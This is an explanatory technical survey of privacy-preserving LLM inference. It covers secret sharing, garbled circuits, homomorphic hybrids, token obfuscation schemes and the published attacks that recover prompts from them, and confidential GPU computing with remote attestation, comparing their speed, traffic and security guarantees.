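One solution is a garbled circuit, an idea from Andrew Yao in the 1980s. Machine A writes the comparison as a circuit of logic gates and picks two random keys for every wire, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. For each row of a gate's truth table, A encrypts the key for the output wire with the two input keys for that row. B has one key per input wire, so it can decrypt exactly one row and get the key it needs for the next gate. B works through the whole circuit without knowing which bits the keys stand for.

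B also needs the keys for its own input bits, and A must not learn those bits. Oblivious transfer makes this possible. It lets a receiver get one of a sender's two messages without revealing which one it chose or learning anything about the other. In one version, the sender starts with two random pads, and the receiver starts with one of them, picked at random. The receiver tells the sender whether to swap the pads so that the receiver's pad covers the message it wants. The sender then sends both messages, each covered by a different pad. Because the sender doesn't know which pad the receiver has, it can't tell from the request which message the receiver wants.

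*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the usual combination as secret sharing for arithmetic and garbled circuits for non-linear steps. Garbled circuits need few rounds, but A has to send an encrypted table for every gate. Many newer systems build comparisons directly from oblivious transfer. They cut the numbers into short blocks. For each block, one machine lists a masked answer for every value the other machine's block could have, and the other machine uses oblivious transfer to pick the entry that matches its block.

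Function secret sharing splits the function, instead of the data, between the machines. A dealer picks a random mask r and gives each machine a key. The machines reconstruct x + r, and each evaluates its key on that number to get a share of the answer. The answer might be, for example, 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. This takes little communication during the prediction, but the keys are large and work only once. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the keys for SIGMA, a 2024 system of this kind, at 45 GB per machine for one prediction with BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT-Base. Delivering them to both machines at one gigabit per second (Gbps) would take 12 minutes.

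A transformer needs many comparisons. Kei and Chow (2025), in *SHAFT*, count one round for a multiplication and eight for a comparison of 64-bit numbers. Softmax over 128 scores usually takes 116 rounds, partly because the machines must first find the largest score. *SHAFT* reduces this to 41 by limiting scores to between −4 and 12 and approaching the result in 16 small steps. *SHAFT* computes GELU as a simple comparison plus a correction made of eight sine waves.

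Even so, these steps produce most of the traffic. In the system of Lu and colleagues, GELU requires about 150 megabytes of traffic per layer of GPT2-base, a small language model, while multiplying a 128 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 768 one requires 5 megabytes. Across the four models that Kei and Chow tested, softmax accounts for 38–55% of the traffic and GELU for 35–40%.

Comparisons let the machines use a polynomial near zero and switch to a straight line for large values, which avoids the out-of-range failures of purely homomorphic systems. Lu and colleagues run existing models this way without retraining them, and BERT-Base scored 90.2% on a question-answering test, compared with 90.3% unencrypted.

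### Who runs the machines

In the simplest arrangement, the client is one of the machines and the provider is the other. They prepare the triples themselves, using oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption, and don't have to trust anyone else. Alternatively, the client and the provider can split their data between two outside servers, as in SHAFT, and go offline during the calculation.

Systems with three servers can work without oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption, though they send more data. PUMA, a three-server system from 2023, took about five minutes per token to generate text with LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. In tests by Lu and colleagues, PUMA was slightly faster on BERT-Base than their own two-party system but sent 10.8 GB, compared with 6.4 GB.

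A trusted dealer can also prepare the triples or function keys. The dealer takes no part in the prediction and never sees the data, but it must not cooperate with either machine. In the example above, if the dealer told A that a is 5, A could add the opened value 2 and recover x.

#### When the servers are not independent

Arrangements with outside servers assume non-collusion, meaning the servers don't combine their shares. Suppose the hospital's vendor runs A and B as two virtual machines in one company's cloud. An administrator with access to both can add 60 and 48 and read the patient's value, and nothing in the protocol would reveal this. Splitting the data still helps if a criminal breaks into only one machine, but the hospital otherwise relies on the company's internal access rules. A third server doesn't help if the same company runs two of the three, because in PUMA's design any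 two servers can reconstruct the data.

A court order could also bring the shares together. If the order reaches only A's owner, the court gets random numbers. If one company owns both machines, or one court has power over both owners, the court could obtain everything the machines still hold. Deleting shares after each answer protects past predictions, but a court might be able to order both owners to keep future shares.

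The assumption that the servers won't collude is much more credible if they have separate owners, administrators and software, and preferably fall under different courts. Kei and Chow rely partly on firms' concern for their reputation, but collusion, like hidden tampering, may leave no trace. The provider also needs the servers to be independent, since they hold shares of its weights. These problems don't arise when the client is one of the two machines, because a court order against the provider yields only the provider's shares.

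Like homomorphic encryption, most of these systems don't stop a machine from changing the answer. Mosformer (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a three-party system based on function secret sharing, does protect against such cheating. Its reported prediction speed is comparable to that of BumbleBee and SHAFT, excluding preparation time.

### Combining sharing with homomorphic encryption

Many two-party systems use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and secret sharing for everything else. GAZELLE introduced this split for image classifiers in 2018. *OptiPrime* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps, which can be followed with the same numbers as before.

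The client has a share of 60, and the provider has a share of 48 and knows the weight, 3. The client encrypts 60 with its own key and sends the ciphertext. The provider adds 48 and multiplies by 3, which gives an encryption of 21 modulo 101. It then subtracts a random number, say 90, and sends the result back. The client decrypts it and gets 32, while the provider keeps 90. Since 32 + 90 equals 21 modulo 101, the client and provider hold shares of the product and can use them in the next non-linear step.

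These hybrids avoid bootstrapping because each new encryption starts with a full set of levels, but they have to send ciphertexts across the network repeatedly. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts at least four switches to sharing and back in every transformer layer, for softmax, GELU and two normalisations. BERT-Base has 12 layers, so it needs at least 48 of these switches, and the client has to decrypt and encrypt data each time.

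Faster chips have limited value here. When Yu and colleagues added a commercial accelerator for homomorphic encryption to Cheetah, an earlier hybrid, the whole prediction ran only 1.37 times as fast because the network had become the bottleneck. They therefore packed the results more densely, which cut the number of ciphertexts the server returns from 256 to eight in one layer of an image classifier. Zhu and colleagues put two sets of numbers into each ciphertext and almost halved the traffic at each switch. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) avoids some switches by merging neighbouring linear steps, and sends half as much data as BumbleBee.

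### Time and traffic

The following results are for a 1 Gbps link of the kind found inside a data centre. The BERT-Base inputs are 128 tokens long. The LLaMA-7B result is for producing one token from an eight-token prompt.

| System | Who computes | Model | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee | Client and provider | BERT-Base | 2.55 min | 6.4 GB |
| BumbleBee | Client and provider | LLaMA-7B | 7.96 min | 6.3 GB |
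| SHAFT | Two servers, with a dealer | BERT-Base | About 41–59 s | About 5.3–6.7 GB |
| EncFormer | Client and provider | BERT-Base | 2.1 min | 2.2 GB |

Both SHAFT figures in the table are estimates. The original paper reported 28.6 seconds and 10.5 GB, but that much data can't cross a 1 Gbps link in that time. In December 2025, Kei and Chow published corrected results, in which SHAFT is 2.6 to 3.7 times as fast as BumbleBee on a local network and sends 62–70% less data than SIGMA. The ranges come from applying these ratios to BumbleBee's 2.55 minutes and to the 17.7 GB that the original paper gives for SIGMA. The EncFormer traffic figure excludes the ciphertexts sent at each switch, which add about 10%.

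In image classification tests by Yu and colleagues, ResNet-18 took 2.9 seconds and the larger ResNet-50 took 14.6 seconds. They don't specify whether they measured these times on their 3 Gbps or 350 megabits per second (Mbps) test network (both speeds are approximate). Across their tests, OptiPrime sent 11% to 59% as much data as Cheetah.

These systems also differ in what they do to the model. EncFormer replaces softmax with a much simpler formula and has to retrain the model for each task. On one language test, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.0%.

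BumbleBee could run the bank's model unchanged, but too slowly for a clerk to use. At eight minutes per token, a 100-token answer would take about 13 hours and generate roughly 600 GB of traffic. BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors, so GPUs would speed up the calculation but not reduce the traffic.

#### From a data centre to a home connection

Zhu and colleagues give times for the same protocol on four network links. They measured the computation time and calculated the network delay from the number of bytes and rounds.

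| Speed | Round-trip delay | GPT2-base, 64 tokens | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | BERT-large, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 0.3 ms | 1.6 min | 2.1 min | 5.3 min |
| 400 Mbps | 4 ms | 2.0 min | 2.9 min | 7.4 min |
| 100 Mbps | 4 ms | 3.2 min | 4.6 min | 12.8 min |
| 100 Mbps | 80 ms | 6.0 min | 8.9 min | 20.6 min |

The first row is typical of two machines in one data centre, and the last is closer to a home user connecting to a distant server. BERT-Base takes more than four times as long on the slower link. The last two rows have the same bandwidth and amount of data, but the longer delay in the last row almost doubles the time because each round has to wait for the one before it.

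Many home connections are worse than the one in the last row because they upload more slowly than they download. Uploading half of the 2.2 GB at 20 Mbps would alone take more than seven minutes. The client also needs a powerful computer. Lu and colleagues gave each side a cloud machine with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, far more than a clerk's laptop has.

These network delays weaken the case for hybrids over purely homomorphic systems. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same encryption library, EncFormer took 180 seconds on a fast link and THOR took 623, more than half of it for bootstrapping. But You and colleagues, using the better software described earlier, ran THOR's program in 24.6 seconds on one A100, while EncFormer needs 2.1 minutes on the same type of GPU. Better software would speed up EncFormer's encrypted arithmetic too, but sending its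 2.2 GB would still take about 18 seconds at 1 Gbps and three minutes at 100 Mbps. Over a home connection, the homomorphic system now looks like the better choice, even though the client may first have to upload many gigabytes of evaluation keys, which it can reuse for later requests.

In a two-party protocol, the client also has to stay online until the end, because it holds one share of every intermediate value and, in a hybrid, the only decryption key. If the clerk's laptop goes to sleep halfway through, the provider can't finish the next softmax. The bank could avoid this by running its half of the protocol on its own server near the provider's data centre. It could also hand its shares to outside servers, but it would then have to trust them not to collude.

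## Scrambled, split and noisy inputs

Answering the bank's clerk under homomorphic encryption would take most of an hour. Other methods run at close to normal speed because the client alters the text, or the values derived from it, and the server then computes on unencrypted numbers. None of these methods comes with a proof that the server learns nothing about the text.

| Method | What the server sees | What has to be true for privacy |
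|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The text without names and identifiers | The rest doesn't reveal the person or the secret |
| Word replacement | The text with some words changed | The context doesn't give away the originals |
| Added noise | Vectors with random errors | The errors hide the words but not the meaning |
| Split inference | Vectors from inside the model | Nobody can work back from a vector to its token |
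| Permutation | Values or tokens in a secret order | Nobody can undo the order, or do without it |

### Removing and replacing words

Redaction suits the hospital fairly well, because the vendor doesn't need a patient's name to calculate a risk score. But the forty numbers remain, and someone with other records might recognise a patient from a rare combination of age, laboratory values and admissions. Redaction is less useful to the bank, because the software can't remove the transactions that the clerk's question depends on.

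Some systems replace words at random instead of deleting them. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the rarest 20% of tokens as sensitive and swaps each for one of the 30 most similar words. It also replaces other words 30% of the time. Most of an account number would probably go through unchanged, because its digits are common.

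The method uses differential privacy, which limits how much more likely a given output can be for one input than for another. At the strictest setting, the limit is a factor of 2.7 per word, and accuracy at judging whether film reviews are positive falls from 90.5% to 82.7%. For two texts that differ in ten words, the factor grows to about 22,000. The limit also can't hold between words with different lists of replacements. If the server receives "asthma", it can rule out every word that doesn't have "asthma" among its 30 neighbours.

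Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, tested two older replacement methods, SANTEXT and RANTEXT, on Qwen2.5-14B. With SANTEXT, the server could still read 63% of the original tokens, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 82% to 51%. With RANTEXT, the server could still read 57% of the tokens, and the score fell to 38%.

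Adding noise to the vectors instead of the words produced similar results. With a method called DP-Forward, the model scored 93.6% on the film-review test, compared with 97.3% without protection, but an attacker who trained a model to reverse the noise recovered 77% of the tokens. With another method, SGT, the attacker recovered 99% of the tokens, even though the noise had cut the MMLU score to 30%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

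*No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) analyses the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. One attack it describes uses a model such as GPT-4 to reconstruct the original prompt from the altered version. The altered text must keep enough meaning for the provider's model to answer it, so a similar model can often be used to infer the original.

### Running the first layers on the client

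In split inference, the client runs the first part of the model and sends the server the resulting vectors, called hidden states. If the client only looks up each token's vector in the model's table, the server can use the same table to recover the tokens. After the first attention layer, each vector also depends on the tokens before it, so the server would seem to need to test every possible prompt.

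Permuting a model's hidden states does not keep the prompt private, because an attacker can recover the tokens one at a time. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) run the model on every token in the vocabulary and keep the one whose vector matches the first hidden state. With that token fixed, they try every token in the second position to match the second hidden state, and so on. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt takes at most 6.4 million trials. Trying the most likely tokens first reduces this to about a hundred trials per position, or roughly two minutes for the whole prompt.

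In tests on 1,000 prompts at six depths in each model, the attack recovered every prompt exactly from Gemma-2-2B and at least 99.7% of them from Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker needs the model's weights, which the provider always has. The conference version, *Hidden No More*, reports that the attack also works against several defences that add noise.

Attackers can also train a classifier on vectors whose text they know. In one example from *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025), a sentence about a music video filmed in support of a song was reconstructed as "videos is filmed for supports of The song". Running more layers on the client doesn't solve the problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reconstructs short prompts from the last layer's vectors and recommends treating those vectors as no less sensitive than the text.

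### Shuffling the values

*PermLLM* (2024) combines secret sharing with shuffling. Steps such as softmax are slow on shares, so one machine receives the real values in a random order and computes these steps normally. The designers acknowledge that they have no information-theoretic proof of security and rely instead on the number of possible orders, which exceeds 2¹¹⁷ for the attention scores alone.

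An attacker can still identify a token without finding the right order. Suppose the token "loan" produces the vector (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and "card" produces (0.5, −0.9, 0.4). A server that receives (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) can sort the values within each of the three vectors and see that the received vector matches "loan". Shuffling the tokens as well adds little protection. Only one vector depends on a single token, so the attacker finds that one first, then the one that depends on two tokens, and so on.

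Thomas and colleagues recovered 99.0–99.9% of prompts exactly from Gemma and 97.6–98.9% from Llama, even with both kinds of shuffling. They conclude that PermLLM and two similar schemes, STIP and Centaur, are insecure.

PermLLM addresses attacks that search for a matching input by sending the shuffled values to the user instead of the provider. This protects the prompt as long as the user runs the machine that receives those values, but it leaves the provider's weights open to the kind of extraction attack described earlier.

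STIP and Centaur cite a theorem that a shuffled vector is, on average, less correlated with the original than a single random weighted sum of its values would be. Both papers assume that nobody could reconstruct the input from such a sum. Thomas and colleagues prove that clearly different vectors usually have different random weighted sums, so an attacker with a list of candidates may need only one such sum to identify a token.

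#### An attack on shuffled caches

KV-Cloak protects the stored keys and values that a provider reuses between requests. It multiplies each block of 16 tokens by secret matrices, adds a marker to one row and shuffles the rows. It uses the same matrices for every block but picks a new shuffle each time from about 21 trillion possible orders.

Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, defeat this scheme by sending a prompt that repeats one token. All 16 rows are then identical before the marker is added, so shuffling changes only the marker's position and can produce only 16 results. The differences between these results reveal the secret matrices. A probe of 2,048 tokens was enough in all 100 trials.

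The attacker can then read other users' blocks. In tests with 3,000 real prompts and eleven models, Yi and colleagues recovered every token in every complete block they examined. A language model then put the tokens into a readable order, usually close to the original. In a separate test, the recovered tokens were enough to identify the right password, card number or similar value among 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

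The attacker needs access to the cache and must get its own request processed with the same secret matrices as the victim's. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services allow this. When they changed the matrices, recovery fell to 0.4% until they repeated the probe. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the vulnerability.

Yi and colleagues propose ordinary authenticated encryption instead. That works for a stored cache, but the server has to decrypt the cache before using it, so the encryption doesn't hide the text from whoever controls the server.

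### Equivariant Encryption

Nesa, a company that runs AI models across many machines, calls a method of this kind "encryption". *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (Buban, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Equivariant Encryption as a middle ground between adding noise and full homomorphic encryption. The client replaces each token with another according to a secret mapping, and the server runs a model transformed to match. The paper claims "complete server blindness", meaning that queries and intermediate values never appear in plaintext on the server.

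The method adds little running time. In one test, Llama 3.1-8B took 456 seconds with the method and 419 without it. In another, which processed requests in large batches, the model took 292 seconds with the method and 294 without it.

Under their definition, decrypting an encrypted message must return the original message, and running the model on the encrypted message and decrypting the result must give the normal answer. Neither condition involves an attacker, so a scheme that leaves the text unchanged would satisfy both.

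Cryptographers use a stricter test. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, and the client picks one at random and encrypts it. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker can guess which one was encrypted noticeably more than half the time, even after seeing encryptions of any other messages it asks for. CKKS is designed to meet this standard by using fresh randomness for every encryption, so encrypting the same number twice gives different ciphertexts.

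A fixed mapping of tokens fails this test. The attacker can choose one message that repeats a token and another that doesn't. If the encrypted message repeats a number, it came from the first message. Otherwise, it came from the second. This works every time, and the attacker doesn't need to learn anything about the mapping.

Buban and colleagues argue that their method is secure because a vocabulary of up to 128,000 tokens has an enormous number of possible mappings. But a newspaper cryptogram, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and people solve these by hand using letter frequencies and familiar words. Buban and colleagues list similar attacks, including using word frequencies, grammar and a second language model to judge guesses. They expect these attacks to require too much computation but report no results from trying them.

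Their analysis also assumes that the attacker sees only the scrambled tokens, but a server has the transformed model too, including its table of token vectors. *DeepInvert* (2026) notes that permuting the vocabulary offers limited protection on its own, because an attacker can often match the permuted vectors to a public table.

Transforming the vectors too makes such matching harder, but the transformation is limited because the model must still give exact answers. Adding two values and then applying GELU gives a different result from applying GELU to each and then adding. A linear transformation that mixes values would therefore change the model's output, while one that only reorders them would not. An attacker can defeat reordering by sorting the values, as Thomas and colleagues showed with other schemes. Equivariant Encryption may stop a casual observer from reading prompts, but it is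 obfuscation and doesn't justify promising that the server can't see users' data.

#### A more thorough version

AloePri, the system that Lin and colleagues built at ByteDance, also uses a secret mapping of tokens. It adds noise to the model's weights and multiplies them by secret matrices to hide the mapping. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, ran at about normal speed under AloePri, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.5%.

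Lin and colleagues tested the method against several attacks. One attack, which compares the altered weights with the public ones, recovered 4.8% of tokens for the DeepSeek model and 25% for Qwen3-14B. For both models, it recovered less than 2% of personal details such as names and phone numbers. When the attacker had other text from the same medical dataset, matching token frequencies put the right token among the top 100 guesses 16.5% of the time.

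This is much better evidence than a count of permutations, but it covers only the attacks tested. A bank would send far more text over a year than a short test uses, and every request would add to the frequency counts unless the bank changed the mapping. The client has to transform the model, so AloePri suits models with public weights, not a provider's secret model.

### Adding cryptography or isolated hardware

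*Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes split inference much safer by encrypting what the client sends. The client runs a public image model, encrypts the resulting features with CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme, and sends them to the server, which applies a small private classifier. The encryption alone protects the input, because the server sees only ciphertexts. The split just reduces the amount of encrypted computation.

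Gecko took between 0.33 and 2.2 seconds per input and exchanged at most 10.8 MB. On chest X-rays it took 0.43 seconds and was 87.7% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary classifier built on the same public model. The hospital could use Gecko for scans, but it wouldn't help the bank's clerk, because answering the clerk requires a whole language model rather than a small classifier.

The client can still try to copy the classifier by sending it many queries. In one test, Wei and colleagues used 6,400 queries to train a copy that was 85.7% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the original. The same attack on an ordinary classifier produced a copy that was 93.1% accurate.

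Talaria, the system described in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, uses isolated hardware instead. A confidential virtual machine, a type of trusted execution environment, handles the plaintext and every step that doesn't need the model's weights. For the steps that do, the virtual machine adds a random mask to the values, sends them to an ordinary GPU and removes the mask's effect from the result. In tests, an attacker recovered 1.34% of prompt tokens with this method, down from about 97.5% without it.

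To remove the mask's effect, the virtual machine needs the product of the mask and the weights, but the provider wants to keep the weights secret. The provider therefore multiplies a fixed set of public vectors by the weights in advance, and the virtual machine builds each mask from random multiples of those vectors. Suppose the only public vector is (1, 1) and the values to hide are (5, 2). If the random multiple is 40, the GPU receives (45, 42). The GPU isn't given the 40, but the masked values still reveal that the first hidden value is 3 larger than the second, as they would with any other multiple.

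Talaria uses more public vectors than this, but always fewer than the number of values in each hidden vector, so some weighted sums of the values remain visible. According to the paper's appendix, masks limited in this way let an attacker recover information exactly. The three attacks tested in the paper don't exploit this weakness. Thomas and colleagues' result suggests that even one exposed sum per token could be enough to identify the token. Using as many independent public vectors as there are values would remove the weakness, but the virtual machine could then calculate the model's weights. As described, Talaria's guarantee comes from the hardware and covers only what stays inside the virtual machine.

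## Confidential hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment uses hardware to keep the machine's owner out. The model inside works on plaintext, so it runs at close to normal speed and needs no retraining, but the client has to trust the chip's design. Before sending anything, the client can ask for remote attestation, a signed report from the chip that identifies the software inside.

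### Protection on the processor

Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer. The hypervisor, the program that manages them, can normally read all their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hypervisor cannot read.

The processor encrypts the confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't read. An engineer who copies the memory, or taps the wires leading to it, gets ciphertext. But the processor's caches and registers hold plaintext, which only access rules built into the chip protect from other software.

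Intel's older SGX protects a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found TDX considerably easier to use for complex software. But with TDX, the client has to trust an entire operating system inside the protected area, and a flaw in any part of it could expose the data.

### Extending it to GPUs

A large language model usually needs GPUs, which have their own memory outside the CPU's protection. NVIDIA added a confidential mode in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and kept it in the Blackwell and Rubin generations. In this mode, the GPU blocks the rest of the machine from accessing its memory. It also switches off debugging connections and performance counters, which could reveal what it is doing.

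*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the processor and GPU work together. The GPU starts up with firmware signed by NVIDIA. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine agrees on an encryption key with that firmware, and programs can run only after the GPU has passed its own attestation. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the driver encrypts each piece of data again and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it. Both sides count the messages, so an attacker who records and resends one gets an error.

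The largest models run across several GPUs. In August 2025, NVIDIA limited each confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU (NVIDIA, 2025). Each virtual machine can now use up to eight, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, and a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs can form a single protected domain. Hopper GPUs exchange data unencrypted over NVLink, the fast connection between them, so NVIDIA assigns all eight GPUs and their switches to one customer. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic.

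#### Is GPU memory encrypted?

Published accounts disagree about whether the GPU's main memory (HBM) is encrypted. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 leaves it unencrypted and the newer B100 encrypts it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open-source research system, describes it as encrypted on the H100 too. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, describe it as unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell. Their company, Tinfoil, sells confidential inference on this hardware.

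NVIDIA's documents support Verma and Drean. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise encryption on all paths into and out of the GPU but don't claim it for HBM, though one sentence about keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories" is ambiguous. The 2025 release notes mention encrypted video memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory sits on separate chips. HBM is much harder to tap because it sits in the same package as the GPU, but anyone who tapped it would find prompts and weights in plaintext.

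| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU's main memory | Isolated only | Isolated only, on the best evidence |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Inside the processor and GPU | Isolated only | Isolated only |

### One request from start to finish

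Suppose the bank's assistant runs on a system like *OpenPcc*, which combines Intel TDX with an H100. *OpenPcc* uses a public model, so the fourth step below, which protects secret weights, comes from the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes.
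2. **Session keys.** The software inside creates a public key and a private key. The private key never leaves the virtual machine.
3. **Signed report.** The processor and the GPU each sign a report on their state. A verification service run by Intel checks both reports and issues a single signed token, which also contains a hash of the public key and a fresh random number.
4. **Release of the weights.** The software sends an attestation report to a key server that the model's owner controls. If the report is valid, the server sends back the key that decrypts the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can open it.
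5. **The client's check.** The bank's software verifies the token's signature and compares the measurements with a published list. It also checks that debugging is off and that the public key it received matches the hash in the token.
6. **Encrypted prompt.** The bank's software uses the public key to set up a shared secret and encrypts the clerk's question with it. The gateway can see which machine the request is for, but not what it contains.
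7. **Sealed answer.** The virtual machine decrypts the question, runs the model and encrypts the answer. It erases the prompt and the cached keys and values before sending the answer back.

The public-key check in the fifth step is easy to overlook. Without it, an attacker between the bank and the server could forward a genuine report with the attacker's own public key, then read everything the bank encrypted with that key.

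Obtaining a token takes about two seconds, but the client can reuse it for up to five minutes. Averaged over 100 requests, attestation adds about 22 milliseconds per request.

### What attestation proves

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip, running in its protected mode, loaded software with a particular fingerprint. If the report includes the session's public key, it also shows that the software holds the matching private key. This assumes that the chip works as designed and that nobody has stolen its signing key. The report doesn't show what the software does with the data.

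Suppose the assistant's provider writes a version of its server that copies every prompt, encrypts the copy with the provider's own key and sends it out of the virtual machine. If the provider secretly installs this in place of the published version, the fingerprint won't match the list and the bank's software won't connect. But if the provider puts the logging version's fingerprint on the list, every check succeeds, and the provider can read the prompts even though the chip still hides them from the cloud operator.

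The bank therefore needs to know what the listed software does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties audit the source code. Whoever compiles the code could still add something, so the running program might not match the source. Their first solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file and can compare it with the published one. Otherwise, auditors can examine the compiled program directly or rely on one that a third party has built and checked.

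A model server is hard to audit because it usually includes a language interpreter and many outside libraries, any of which could contain a flaw. An attacker who exploits such a flaw after startup can take control of the server without changing the fingerprint that the hardware recorded.

The fingerprint also has to cover the program that would do the logging. *OpenPcc* states this as a guarantee, but its list of implemented checks includes only the fingerprint of the virtual machine's firmware. That would be enough only if the firmware blocked any other operating system or server program from starting. The prototype also accepts processors with an "out of date" security status, which may lack fixes for known flaws.

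### Protecting the weights

The same hardware can protect a model from theft by a cloud operator's administrators or by a customer that runs the model in its own data centre. NVIDIA has published a reference design for the second case, in which the customer keeps its data in an environment it controls and the provider keeps control of the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic store the weights encrypted, and a key server releases the key only to approved software. The program that loads the weights can't contain secrets, because all parties can inspect it. It must use the decrypted weights only to run the model. The same program can load many models, so its fingerprint doesn't identify which one it loads.

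Security then depends heavily on the key server. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient choice, but a criminal who takes over the provider's administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. A server on the provider's premises avoids this, but the provider has to build it securely and verify attestation reports correctly. The provider can also create and keep the key inside a trusted execution environment, so that nobody ever holds a copy outside it.

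Old software is another risk. If the provider retires a loader because of a security flaw but forgets to revoke the loader's access to the key, an attacker can run the old version, exploit the flaw and take the weights. The old version would pass attestation because it is genuine software. An attacker can also keep stolen ciphertext and decrypt it if the key leaks years later.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security for models whose theft would be dangerous. The fourth level is meant to withstand state-sponsored groups, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable governments. Both call for confidential computing when it is available, with keys created inside the protected environment, audited code and protection against physical attacks.

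Current GPUs don't clearly meet the last requirement. Nertney and Mandakolathur claim protection against basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connection to the processor, but explicitly exclude sophisticated ones. A government that could seize a server might well attempt a sophisticated attack. Guards and locked buildings are therefore still needed, which is awkward for a provider that puts its model in a customer's building.

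Nor does the hardware stop a client from copying a model through ordinary queries, as in the attack on Gecko.

### What it costs

Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 on two servers with recent Intel processors. On a single processor, with 1,024-token prompts and 128-token answers, SGX added 4.8% to 6.2% overhead compared with ordinary operation. TDX added 5.5% to 10.7%, which includes the overhead of running a virtual machine.

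Overhead rose sharply when the model used two processors, to between 12% and 24% with TDX and up to 230% with SGX. The link between the processors encrypts everything that crosses it, and neither system could reliably keep data close to the processor that needed it. The 70-billion-parameter model was too big for one processor's memory and produced text more slowly than people read.

On a rented H100, confidential mode reduced the throughput of the seven-billion-parameter model by 4.4% to 7.5%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer prompts. The GPU was much faster than the CPUs but more expensive to rent. The confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPUs when the server handled only a few requests at once, and about the same at batches of 128.

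These results apply to both earlier examples. The hospital could run its small classifier on a confidential processor without a GPU. The bank needs to protect both the model and the search for passages in the customer's file. Chrapek and colleagues found that a complete retrieval system lost only 6–7% of its speed inside TDX.

#### Several GPUs together

Newer tests of Blackwell systems give very different figures. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports small losses in speed on carefully configured servers. NVIDIA used inference software that it had helped adapt to confidential mode, while Verma and Drean tested vLLM, a popular inference program, without such changes. The table gives the reduction in speed for each.

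| Source | Hardware | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | 4 GPUs | A mixture-of-experts model | About 1.5% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | 8 GPUs | A mixture-of-experts model | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | A B300 system | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | 4 B300 | Kimi K2.6 | 27–41% |
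| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6 | 30–57% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. In its own table, 12 of the 14 configurations lost more than 2%, though the average loss was still low, at about 3.9%. Verma and Drean also found losses of about 1% with adapted software, so their results don't contradict NVIDIA's, although they generally ran each test only once per setting. The results differ mainly because of the software and the number of simultaneous requests.

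#### Where the time goes

Confidential computing hardly slows the calculations themselves. Yin and Wang (2026), who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. But language models on the same kind of system lost 13–27% of their throughput, because the processor and GPU constantly exchange data and commands through the bounce buffer.

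Every command to start a calculation takes longer, 26 microseconds instead of 7.4 in Verma and Drean's tests. A token that needs 1,000 separate commands would therefore take about 19 milliseconds longer. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a group.

Reading each finished token back from the GPU causes another delay. Normally the CPU prepares the next step while the token is being copied, but in confidential mode it may have to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Adapted software runs the copy in a separate thread so that the main program can continue.

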